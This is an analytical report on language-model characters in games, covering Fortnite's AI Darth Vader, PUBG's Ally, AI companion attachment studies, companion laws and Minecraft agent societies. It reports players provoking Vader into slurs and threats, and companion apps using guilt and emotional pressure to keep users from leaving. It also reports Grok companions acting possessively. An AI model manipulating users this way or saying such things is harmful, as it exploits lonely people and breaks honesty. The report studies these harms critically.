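Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online game Fortnite on 16 May 2025. According to Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), he appeared as a powerful enemy, or boss, and the first player to recruit him could talk to him, as could that player's teammates. THESPIKE.GG's *Fortnite's AI Darth Vader* explains that players pressed a button to speak to him, in English and one at a time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his lines, and an ElevenLabs model turned them into speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who voiced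 Vader in the Star Wars films and had died the year before.

Epic suggested asking Vader about the Force or about tactics for the end of a match. Players soon tried other subjects. Kotaku quoted a clip in which the streamer LoserFruit used a swear word in a question about food. Vader repeated the word and then told her that "such vulgarity does not become you." The reply was in character and already expressed disapproval, so an instruction to disapprove of bad language would not have prevented it. An instruction never to repeat such words, or a filter on his replies, might have prevented it.

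Other clips were worse, including one described in Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*, in which Vader appeared to use an anti-gay slur. Dark Horizons repeated another site's list of his first-day behaviour, which included threats, a remark about a female character's body and insults about languages other than English. It also included an allegation that he had "eliminated players on the same side as him for calling him daddy." The clips are reasonable evidence of what Vader could be made to say, though players naturally shared the most shocking ones. The list is weaker evidence, and Dark Horizons treated it as unconfirmed.

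Epic announced a fix at 11:19 am Eastern time on the day of Vader's release, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader*. In a statement quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, Epic said it had made the change "within 30 minutes of this happening in-game" and that it shouldn't happen again. Epic did not explain what it had changed. A list of banned words would have stopped the swearing, but not threats or insults in ordinary words.

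Epic had also restricted who could talk to Vader. Players had to be at least 13, or older where the age of digital consent is higher, and children with restricted accounts needed a parent's permission. A new setting let parents turn off written and voice communication with AI features, which prevented their child from talking to Vader or hearing him. These controls did not improve what Vader said to the players who could still talk to him.

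In a dispute over the voice, separate from the swearing, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge on 19 May against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary. The union alleged that the company had changed the terms of employment by using AI-generated voices without notifying the union or bargaining with it. Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the union objected more to the process than to the technology. Jones's family had approved the use of his voice, and Disney, which owns Star Wars, said that Epic had worked in close consultation with them. The family's consent does not answer the complaint, because the family could not speak for the union's members.

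### PUBG Ally

KRAFTON's *Patch Notes* (2026) describe Ally Duo, a mode separate from the main game in which each player teamed up with a talking AI character named Ella. It was open from 17 June to 1 July 2026. Up to 64 people, Ellas and ordinary bots fought on a single map. Voice chat with other people was off, so players could talk only to Ella. Players needed a fairly powerful NVIDIA graphics card and had to accept separate terms before playing.

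Ella could collect equipment, drive, mark enemies, shoot and talk about all of it in English, Korean or Chinese. She could not parachute in without her player, and she left the match when the player died. KRAFTON calls her a "co-playable character" and a companion. The system can remember a player's name and favourite weapons between matches, but it is meant to help in matches, unlike AI companions designed for a lasting relationship.

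KRAFTON prepared for the test by renting whole internet cafes, where more than 1,000 players played about 40,000 matches with development versions. According to Inven Global, the team scored teammates with its own formula, based on measures of dialogue and action, but the testers ranked the versions quite differently. KRAFTON then repeatedly adjusted the formula to match what players valued. Without the testers, it could have kept improving Ella's score without making her a better teammate.

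The developers told NVIDIA that testers consistently valued quick replies. Several also mentioned that the teammate remembered their favourite weapons and landing spots. One tester gave their name once and heard the teammate use it in the next match. The developers chose which comments to pass on and gave no counts, so these remarks show what pleased some testers but not how many were disappointed.

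In the public test, Ella followed basic orders and pointed out useful items, but her perception was inconsistent, according to AllThings.How's hands-on account, *PUBG Ally Duo*. She marked an enemy more than 200 metres away through trees, then moments later said no enemies were in sight when several were plainly visible. She also said a supply crate was gone when it was still there, and stood by without firing while an enemy shot from point-blank range.

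KRAFTON's description of the system suggests where these errors came from. Ella learns about her surroundings from game data, not from the picture on the screen, which may be how she found an enemy behind trees. For the same reason, she can miss something obvious if the tool leaves it out or if she answers from an old result. The language model probably did not cause her failure to shoot, since the behaviour tree controls immediate reactions in combat.

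Two weeks after the test closed, Ally was still in development. In the Korean article *Users Dislike AI Bots That Are Too Good* (Kwak, 2026), Seong Jun-sik, who leads KRAFTON's research on AI for games, said the company was considering everything from a teammate that only fills an empty place to one as skilled as a person. KRAFTON aimed to make a humanlike partner that people would want to play with, rather than one that beats them. It also planned to bring its AI technology gradually to its other studios.

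One of Ally's developers was due to give a talk in November with "insights from live deployment," according to the AI and Games Conference's programme entry, *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026). That phrase could refer to the two-week test, so it is not evidence that Ella has returned to the game.

### What testing caught and what it missed

A talking character can say something harmful, be exploited by players, or play badly. These failures may overlap, but each needs a different remedy. When Vader used a slur, the words themselves were harmful, so Epic had to control what he said. When players provoke a character into attacking its own team, the operator can remove attacks on teammates from its available actions without changing its dialogue. When an AI teammate doesn't shoot back, the developer needs to improve the game code.

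Testing before release was most useful for catching bad play. In trials, KRAFTON found that remote models were too slow and that its own formula did not match what players wanted, and it dealt with both problems before the public test. It missed other problems, such as the silent gun and the missing crate. But any tester who plays a few matches will notice a bad teammate, so failures of this kind are comparatively easy to find.

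Epic's testing did not prevent the swearing, either because nobody found the problem before release or because Epic underestimated it. KRAFTON was more open about its precautions. Its *Safe and Responsible AI, Ally* (2026) reports that people inside and outside the company looked for weaknesses in a wide range of scenarios. KRAFTON trained Ally to stay neutral on politics and religion, refuse sexual content and direct players at risk of self-harm to professional help. It also had to teach the model that "kill him" is a normal thing to say in PUBG. The company acknowledged that Ally might still break these rules occasionally, but it did not publish how often testers had gotten Ally to break them. Without that figure, readers cannot judge how well the precautions worked.

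Even thorough testing can miss a rare failure. If a character says something seriously harmful in one match out of 100,000, there is a 67% chance that 40,000 test matches will not reveal it. In a million matches after release, it would happen about ten times. Some players also enjoy breaking a character, and they try unusual remarks on purpose and copy whatever works, so a failure that almost never happens in normal play can become common in an afternoon.

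Developers can reduce misuse by restricting what a character will discuss. Ella refused to talk about anything outside the match and kept describing herself as a walking PUBG encyclopedia. This gave players less opportunity to steer her into inappropriate responses, but AllThings.How found her dull compared with a real squad. Epic had made the opposite choice with Vader, who appealed to players because they could ask him almost anything. Neither company has published enough to show how much safer a narrower conversation is.

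### What players say after a short session

The most encouraging study of talking characters comes from the University of Bristol and Meaning Machine, the studio that made the game tested. In the study, 68 people played Dead Meat, a murder mystery in which players question suspects in their own words (WN Hub, 2026). Of these, 95% enjoyed the game and 97% found it rewarding. About three-quarters felt they could express themselves and make significant choices, though one participant found the freedom both exciting and daunting.

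WN Hub summarized the study without saying who paid for it. The studio had an obvious interest in the result, and its co-founder used the findings to argue that AI can create new kinds of play. This is a reason to read the full paper before relying on the percentages. The researchers planned to publish it at the end of 2026.

If the percentages are accurate, nearly everyone in the study enjoyed the game, but that doesn't show the language model was the reason. People who volunteer to play a murder mystery may well enjoy one with scripted dialogue too, and WN Hub mentions no such version for comparison. Novelty probably also helped, since questioning a suspect aloud or in your own words is still unusual in a game.

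In the LeagueBot experiment, Lee, Cho and Yoo had 33 beginners at League of Legends play under every condition, so differences in skill between people could not explain the results. With the voice assistant, participants found the game less mentally demanding and less tense, and felt less pressure to perform well. However, they knew when they had the assistant and could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. They also mentioned practical limitations. The experiment is decent evidence that an assistant can make a hard game feel easier for a while, but not that beginners who use one keep playing or learn more.

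*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* covers other short experiments on agency, mental effort, trust and enjoyment, and finds no consistent benefit across them. It also points out that when people come back repeatedly, they get better at the game, the character accumulates memories, and the operator may replace the model behind it, none of which a participant who plays once experiences.

Short studies are even less informative about rare harms. If none of 68 participants had become distressed or played compulsively, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%, which would be 40,000 people in a game with a million players. The calculation also assumes that the harm would appear in the first session, but it would usually take weeks or months for someone to come to rely on a character or stop playing with friends because of it.

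KRAFTON was in a better position to study repeated play. Its testers averaged up to 40 matches each, enough for some of the novelty to wear off, but KRAFTON has not published a comparison of their first and last matches. For a proper test, researchers would randomly give some players a talking character and others the same character with written lines, then follow both groups for several months. They would need surveys and records of how often people played and with whom. They should also keep contacting players who quit, because surveying only those who remain would make almost any character look popular.

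## AI companions and players' attachment

People grew fond of game characters long before those characters could hold a conversation. One player in a 1990s text world missed the bot Julia when it was offline. Companions built on language models remember their users and answer at any hour, and some use game-like scores and rewards. Studies from 2025 and 2026 followed people who used these companions for weeks or months. Almost all of this evidence comes from chat apps, so it applies to games only indirectly.

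### How researchers recognise attachment

Psychologists call a one-sided bond with a performer or fictional character a *parasocial relationship*. Scripted game characters are convenient for studying these bonds because every player hears the same lines and researchers can change how often a character appears. *It's Dangerous to Go Alone* (Whitfield, 2026) used a role-playing game made for the study to examine how a companion's presence and players' attachment to it relate to loneliness and mood.

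*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) counts a bond as attachment only if it meets four conditions: the person keeps seeking contact, feels distress at separation, says that the relationship matters, and still does all this after the novelty has worn off. Warm feelings after a play session are therefore not enough. The paper suggests a test lasting months, in which researchers log every contact and then interrupt contact, for example with a maintenance break. The operator of an online game could run this test with little extra work, since the game's server already records who talks to which character.

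### What a language model adds

A scripted companion can use the player's name and refer to earlier choices, but only in ways that a writer prepared. PUBG's AI teammate could remember a player's favourite weapon between matches. *Systematizing LLM Persona Design* (Sun and Wu, 2025) describes romantic companions as also keeping past conversations and tracking the state of the relationship, so a character can ask the next day about a bad night the user mentioned. *ChatNPC*, a game companion described in *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (2026), also adapts its replies to changes in the player's emotions. In *LLM-Driven NPCs*, Song (2025) built a prototype character that carries its memory from a game to the chat service Discord, so the conversation can continue after the player closes the game.

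Companions are also available day and night at little or no cost, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that users need not worry about annoying them. An affection score, which rises when the user does what the character likes, works like experience points in a role-playing game and gives the user a reason to return that has little to do with the conversation.

It is less clear how much each feature contributes to attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial of a chatbot that could draw on earlier conversations for only some participants. Memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction* (2026) links free conversation with LLM game characters to a greater sense of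 autonomy than players have with traditional characters, but also to more mental effort and less trust.

### Ani's levels and streaks

Ani is an anime-style companion in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok is not a game, but its companions use several game mechanics. Common Sense Media, a family media group, describes them in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), based on tests its staff ran between November 2025 and January 2026 using accounts for ages 13 to 17.

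Talking to a Grok companion and doing things it "likes" raises the relationship level. Regular use builds a streak, which unlocks clothing for the character. Missing a day normally erases a streak, so users with longer streaks have more to lose. Push notifications invite users back, sometimes to continue a sexual scene. Users who want to spend more time with a companion can pay for a subscription that gives them more access.

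The details of the scoring are uncertain. Analytics Insight's *How to Talk with Ani Using Grok Companion Mode* says that Ani's affection score ranges from −10 to +15, that a friendly or curious exchange can add 1 to 6 points, and that a sexual mode is available at higher levels. At 6 points each, three exchanges would take a user from zero to the maximum, so the guide's account is probably incomplete.

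The testers also found that companions acted possessively and compared themselves with users' real friends. Good Rudi, the red panda companion meant for teenagers, began replying in the adult companions' voices during long conversations. Common Sense Media concluded that the features create dependency. Its tests are good evidence of what Grok rewarded at the time, but Common Sense Media did not follow ordinary users, so the tests can't show how many became dependent.

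The Chinese games company miHoYo tried nearly the opposite design in June 2026 with *BSide: Olivia Lin*. According to Inven Global's *The Era of the AI Lover Is Coming*, the app puts a music student on the user's desktop, where she plays the piano and exchanges letters with the user. It has no combat, small in-app purchases or daily tasks. If people became as attached to Olivia as to Ani, that would suggest constant presence matters more to attachment than scores and streaks.

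### One journalist's sessions with Wolf

In 404 Media's *I Replaced My Friends With AI Because They Won't Play Tarkov*, the journalist Matthew Gault describes playing the shooting game Escape from Tarkov with Wolf, a companion from Questie.AI, a service separate from the game. Wolf watched Gault's shared screen, criticised his armour and ammunition, and helped him look for an electric drill in a shopping mall. It told him he was "bunched up in that doorway like a Christmas ham" when another player caught him there.

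Gault, who calls himself an AI hater, had started this partly as a joke. He found it almost as good as playing with friends, but stopped because he disliked how much he wanted to continue. His wife tried the service in Final Fantasy XIV and turned it off within minutes because it gave wrong advice and constant praise.

Questie.AI charged $20 a month for 500 credits, which were consumed with use. Gault had 466 left when he logged off. A user who runs out can move to a more expensive plan, so the company earns more from people who struggle to stop using Wolf.

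This single account shows only that the appeal can surprise a sceptic. Gault's experience also doesn't meet the four conditions for attachment above. He wanted more contact, but he had used Wolf only briefly and reported no distress at giving it up.

### Trials of chatbots and companions

Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran the most informative experiment. They changed how strongly a language model sought a relationship by altering its internal activity directly:

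$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activity at some point in its network, $v$ is a direction that corresponds to warm, personal talk, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. At $\lambda = +1$ the chatbot joked, claimed to have experiences and confided in the user, while at $\lambda = -1$ it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different strengths and topics, and had them chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

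People who talked to the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended than people who talked to the colder ones. The average difference was a modest 6 points on a 100-point scale, and sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. People found the warmer versions more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. This matters for design because a company that judges a companion by its first few conversations will overestimate how much people go on enjoying it.

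*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, either by text or with one of two voices, and varied the kind of conversation. These conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. Because the researchers did not assign the extra use, the trial can't show whether it caused these outcomes.

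*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games among 183 people over three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. A trial of this size with two equal groups would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Participants told to chat with Replika may also react differently from people who seek it out.

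None of the three trials tested a companion inside a game. The only games in them were the word games used as a control.

### Loneliness as cause and effect

Surveys reach people who chose to use a companion. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a chat app with millions of personas. Those who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 lower on a standardised scale of well-being (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). In general, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. People with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using the app.

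That last result makes the others hard to interpret. Suppose that 200 of a game's 1,000 players are lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 30. Forty per cent of the lonely players use a companion, which lowers their scores by 5 points. Ten per cent of the others use it, with no effect. The 160 users now average 42.5 and the 840 non-users about 34. A survey would find that users are lonelier than non-users, even though the companion made half of the users less lonely and none lonelier.

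Stanford University (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, who led the Character.AI research, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether engaging with AI made people lonelier.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, followed adults in four countries for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the study had 2,149 participants, 26% to 30% of whom used chatbots socially at any given time. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use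 did not predict later disconnection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

Yang's group also went back to Character.AI users after about 12 months. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who used the app more intensively spent less time with others in person (coefficient −0.17), and that people who spent more time with others in person had higher well-being (about 0.14). The product of the two coefficients is −0.024, so someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about a fortieth of a standard deviation lower through reduced in-person contact.

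Even that small estimate may not reflect an effect of the app. The researchers measured current use, time with people and final well-being in the same follow-up survey, so some users may have lost touch with friends first and turned to the app afterwards. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered that survey, and those who didn't may have been doing much better or much worse than those who did.

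Comfort and distress can also occur in the same person. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of similar people. The users wrote more about their relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In interviews with 18 companion users, many said they had turned to AI when they were lonely, grieving or going through a break-up. A companion might make someone feel better for an evening and still leave them with fewer friends a year later, so a study has to measure both effects.

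### When a companion changes or disappears

After Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, users described their companions as "cold" and "lobotomized", according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines similar protests after OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT. Some people also want to leave their AI companions but fail to. A young adult interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) could not stay "broken up" for more than a few days and said, "It feels like taking drugs."

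These accounts come from people with strong feelings. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a wider pattern in 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms between 2023 and 2026. It used earlier Reddit posts and unaffected communities to predict how much distress users would have expressed without these events. Compared with this prediction, actual posts showed immediate rises in anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal expression. Several of these effects were larger when a change removed more of what sustained the relationship.

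Apart from shutdowns and complete loss of access, the study included only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction, which probably makes the average effect look worse than it is. Distressed users may also post more after a change, while contented users stay silent. The study is therefore better evidence that some changes hurt users than of how many users any one change hurts.

None of the 19 platforms was a conventional game. PC Gamer's *Judging by the GPT-4o situation, game developers will have a big problem* raises the question of how players would react if a patch changed the personality of a character they had confided in for 1,000 hours. Game operators routinely patch characters and eventually shut down servers, so they will face this problem if LLM companions become popular. Warning players might help, since Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less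 loss when they knew in advance that an AI interaction would end, particularly if they were strongly attached. Yet no major companion platform has designed a deliberate ending, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot*.

### Replies that delay a goodbye

Some AI companions try to keep users from ending a chat. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps with 200 conversations each. The researchers chatted briefly with each app, said goodbye and classified its reply. PolyBuzz used guilt, pressure or another emotional tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish, a wellness app, in none.

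The study's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; the average across all six apps is 31.2%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the chats and the goodbyes came from a prepared list. The audit is still good evidence of how the apps replied. It can't show whether the companies wanted these replies or the models picked them up in training, though Flourish shows that an app can avoid them.

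In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time stayed |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care." (control) | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
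| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| "No, you're not going." (grabs the user's arm) | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The promise of one more thing produced almost 16 times as many messages as the control, although the paper's summary gives the figure as "up to 14×". The ratio is so large because people in the control group wrote almost nothing. The extra time was under a minute and a half. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people kept writing, 75% of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

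Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, while guilt and enjoyment did not. Guilt may take longer to develop than the 15 minutes people spent with Jessie, so the appeal "I exist solely for you" could work better after a year. That appeal is also more clearly manipulative, because it misleads people about what the software needs from them. "One more thing" is closer to a television cliffhanger, unless the companion has nothing to tell. In another experiment, such tactics made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it, so a company that uses them may lose customers later.

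### How companion laws treat game characters

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like, adaptive replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The law firm ZwillGen stresses that the system only has to be capable of this, even if it wasn't designed for it.

The law requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for human, and to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. When operators know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the companion is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not prohibit companions from making users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

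The California bill exempts a bot that is "a feature of a video game" if the bot replies only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or maintain a dialogue on unrelated topics. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill lost some supporters because it exempted video games and smart speakers and dropped outside audits.

Other states followed, and *AI Companion Legislation in the United States*, by Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, counts twelve with chatbot or companion laws by July 2026. Idaho, Oregon, Washington and Connecticut have game exemptions similar to California's, but New York and Nebraska have none. Connecticut's law, which began to take effect in October 2026, goes further than California's in limiting how companions retain users. Operators must prevent companions from asking minors to buy things to maintain the relationship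 and from feigning distress to keep them from leaving.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Inven Global reports that they bar operators from inducing emotional dependence by catering excessively to users, and from offering "virtual lovers" to minors. The rules target the emotional interaction itself, so they seem likely to cover AI dating games.

Three characters show how California's exemption might work, assuming each were available there.

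| Character | Part of a video game? | Keeps to the game? | Unable to discuss the listed subjects? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella, PUBG's AI teammate | Yes | Almost always | Not entirely | Exempt on a lenient reading |
| Darth Vader in Fortnite | Yes | No | Probably not | Not exempt, but perhaps not a companion |
| Ani in Grok | No, despite the levels and streaks | No | No, she offers erotic role play | Covered by the law |

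Ella may not qualify for the exemption because it requires that a character "cannot" discuss self-harm. Her developers trained her to direct players at risk of self-harm to professional help, and a strict court might count that as discussing self-harm. A character that ignored a suicidal player would then qualify more easily than one that tried to help. A strict reading would also leave almost no LLM character exempt, because no instruction or training makes it impossible for a language model to raise a subject. Courts would do better to ask whether the operator had taken effective measures.

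Vader talked about almost anything, so he doesn't qualify for the exemption. But the exemption matters only if he could sustain a relationship with a player, and a boss recruited for one match may not be able to. If Epic let him remember players between matches, the law would probably cover him. Irvin and colleagues, who advise companies at a law firm with a games practice, add that a regulator might not count him as a feature of the game because his language model came from Google. This seems strained, since the exemption, as written, doesn't depend on who supplied the model. Their warning about characters that also exist outside the game is more convincing, and Song's character on Discord would be an example.

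The exemption depends on what a character talks about, not on how attached players become to it. A farming game could include a villager who remembers every player and begs them not to log off, saying the harvest will fail. As long as she can only talk about the farm, she is exempt in California. Connecticut's rule against feigned distress wouldn't apply to her either, because the state's game exemption excludes her from the definition of a companion.

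## Societies of agents in Minecraft and other virtual worlds

A companion usually deals with one person at a time, but when many agents share a world, they also affect one another and can produce results that nobody designed. This happened in World of Warcraft in 2005, when scripted pets and shopkeepers helped spread a disease through the game's cities. Since 2024, researchers have put groups of LLM agents in Minecraft and other virtual worlds and reported that the agents developed professions, changed laws and spread a religion. It is less clear how much of this emerged from the agents' interactions, because their prompts already contained some of it.

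### The Corrupted Blood outbreak

On 13 September 2005, Blizzard opened a new area of World of Warcraft called Zul'Gurub. Its most powerful enemy, Hakkar, sometimes infected a player with Corrupted Blood, a disease that drained health and passed to anyone nearby. Blizzard meant the disease to make that fight harder. *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds* (Lofgren and Fefferman, 2007) describes how it spread beyond Zul'Gurub. Some infected players teleported to cities before the disease had killed them or worn off. Others dismissed their pets during the fight to save them from dying. The game stored each pet with its infection, so calling the pet back in a crowded city started a new outbreak, even if the owner had recovered.

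Corrupted Blood killed weak characters almost at once, but two features of the game kept it from running out of victims as players died or fled. Blizzard had made its shopkeepers and guards very strong to stop players from killing them, so these NPCs survived the disease and infected whoever came near. Players with healing powers also kept reviving dead characters, who then caught it again. Each feature was sensible on its own, but together they caused an epidemic, a clear case of emergent behaviour that involved no learning or language model.

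Blizzard tried to quarantine infected players, failed, and ended the outbreak by resetting the servers. During the outbreak, some players left the cities or stopped playing, while healers rushed in to help and probably prolonged the epidemic by keeping infected characters alive. According to Nautilus' *How World of Warcraft Might Help Head Off the Next Pandemic* (2014), some strong players infected weaker ones on purpose, and others formed a militia to enforce the quarantine. Lofgren and Fefferman, both epidemiologists, exposed their own characters out of curiosity, a behaviour they had never included in their models.

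Lofgren and Fefferman argued that games could fill a gap in epidemiology, because computer models rely on assumptions about how people will behave in an epidemic, while in a game real people make the decisions. *Modeling infectious diseases dissemination through online role-playing games* (2007) had already suggested using such worlds to test ways of controlling disease. Lofgren and Fefferman wanted planned outbreaks with known infection rates, repeated on different servers. They suggested that players could consent through the game's licence agreement, though this consent would be weak if few players read it.

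Researchers could learn much less from the 2005 outbreak itself. Blizzard had not recorded where players were or how they moved, so Lofgren and Fefferman relied on forum posts and videos, which show that a behaviour occurred but not how common it was or how much it mattered. They go beyond this evidence when they write that human decisions drove the failure of the quarantine, since they also blame the disease's extreme contagiousness and Blizzard's inability to seal off an area. Nobody counted the infected players either. The often-repeated figure of 4 million is roughly the number of subscribers the game had at the time.

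Death in World of Warcraft is also temporary. The economist Edward Castronova told Nautilus that losing a character is more like losing a pet than dying. Lofgren agreed that nobody could "cut and paste" the results into the real world. He used the outbreak as a source of ideas, and his later models of hospital infections included doctors and nurses who forget to wash their hands. That seems the right use for it, because a game can reveal a behaviour that a model left out, even if it can't show how often people would do it in real life.

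### How Project Sid's agents worked

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company Altera put groups of LLM agents into Minecraft to see whether they would develop features of a civilization. Each agent had ten modules running at the same time, including memory, goals, speech and physical skills, so fast modules could react to danger while slower ones were still planning.

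Modules that run separately can produce contradictory outputs. If one agent asks another for a pickaxe, the second agent's speech module may answer "Sure thing!" while its action module sends it exploring. The first agent then plans around a pickaxe it won't receive. Altera addressed this with a central module that received selected information from the others, made one decision and passed it to both speech and action. Another module, for social awareness, summarized what nearby agents were doing and how they seemed to feel.

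In a 50-agent test, the social modules affected the strength of agents' opinions of one another more than their accuracy. A language model rated each agent's likeability from the agent's personality description, and the researchers compared this rating with the other agents' opinions of that agent. For agents whom at least five others had judged, the correlation was 0.81 with the modules and 0.62 without them. Each extra point of likeability raised the others' opinion by 0.37 points with the modules and 0.16 points without them.

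The experiments on jobs and taxes each used about 30 agents for 20 minutes. The one on religion used 500 agents for two and a half hours. Altera also tried running more than 1,000 agents at once, but this overloaded its Minecraft server and agents sometimes stopped responding, so it left those runs out of the results.

### Jobs in the village

In the first experiment, 30 agents started in the same village with identical personalities and the same goal of surviving and building an efficient community. Every five to ten seconds, each agent received a summary of what the others were doing and chose a subgoal. GPT-4o then assigned each agent a role based on its subgoals. Farmers, miners, guards, engineers and blacksmiths emerged, and most agents kept their roles. Their actions largely matched these roles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards crafting fences.

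The prompts partly explain this. They gave every agent the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore, which suggests most of the jobs. They also told agents to keep the same subgoal unless they had none or had already achieved it, so it is not surprising that roles lasted. When the researchers changed the one sentence that stated the shared goal, a military society produced scouts and strategists, and an artistic village produced curators and collectors. Those roles came from the new sentence and from what GPT-4o had learned about armies and art.

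However, no prompt specified which agent should do which job. When the researchers removed the social awareness module as a control, the agents' roles became similar and changed often. They ran each condition three times. The difference between conditions is fairly good evidence that identical agents divided the work by responding to one another. If the control agents were also instructed to keep their subgoals, that instruction alone can't explain why roles lasted with the module.

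### A vote on taxes

The second experiment had 25 ordinary agents, three influencers who argued for higher or lower taxes, and an election manager. A written constitution required agents to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest whenever they received a signal. During the first five tax collections, the agents commented on the constitution, the manager turned their comments into amendments, and the agents voted on them. The new rules took effect after the fifth collection, and five more collections followed.

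Agents paid about 20% in tax under the original constitution. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the new constitution lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. Payments rose with pro-tax influencers. Altera had not included any police to enforce payment.

The prompts also specified much of this result. The anti-tax influencer's prompt said that the rate "should be around 5-10%", the same range that became law, and the pro-tax influencer's prompt asked for at least 25%. The researchers had also designed the voting procedure. Agents that paid 20% after reading a rule that set the tax at 20% were following instructions, as LLMs normally do. The agents' own contribution was the spread of opinions from three influencers to enough voters to change the law.

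The experiment had two control conditions, and the researchers ran each version four times with each kind of influencer. In the first, the constitution stayed the same whatever the agents said, and their payments didn't change. The influencers therefore changed behaviour by getting the law changed, not by persuading agents to ignore it. In the second, agents could change the constitution but lacked their social, goal and grounding modules, and payments rose whichever side the influencers took. The researchers did not test a group that could amend the constitution but had no influencers, so we can't tell what tax rate the agents would have chosen by themselves.

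### Pastafarian priests

The third experiment placed 500 agents in and around six towns. Twenty of them were priests of Pastafarianism, a real-world parody religion. Their prompts described them as determined to convert others and good at linking the faith to other people's interests. The number of converts was still rising after two hours, and the faith reached other towns as priests and converts travelled.

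The prompts supplied both the religion and the missionaries, so only the religion's spread could have been emergent. The measure of conversion was very loose, counting any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert and any that said "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect one. Even an agent that said "I will never be a Pastafarian" would have counted as a direct convert. Agents could move up this scale but never down, so the total could not fall.

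This experiment was run only once, with no control condition. The phrase "Spaghetti Monster" probably did spread from agent to agent, since few agents would have mentioned it without the priests. That is evidence that agents repeat what they hear, but repeating a phrase is much less than adopting a religion. Indirect conversion is even weaker evidence, because agents counted this way may simply have been talking about food.

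Ahn and colleagues also report that different ideas became popular in different towns, such as environmental projects in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater. Each town began with only 33 agents, whose personalities a language model had generated at random, so pranks could have become popular in Clearwater because a few of its agents were inclined to them from the start. A language model also produced the list of popular ideas, which even included "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", an error in which agents became fixated on one resource.

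Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't show how democracy or money would arise among beings that had never heard of either, because the agents run on models trained on human writing. Better controls would not remove this limit.

### Longer runs and repeated worlds

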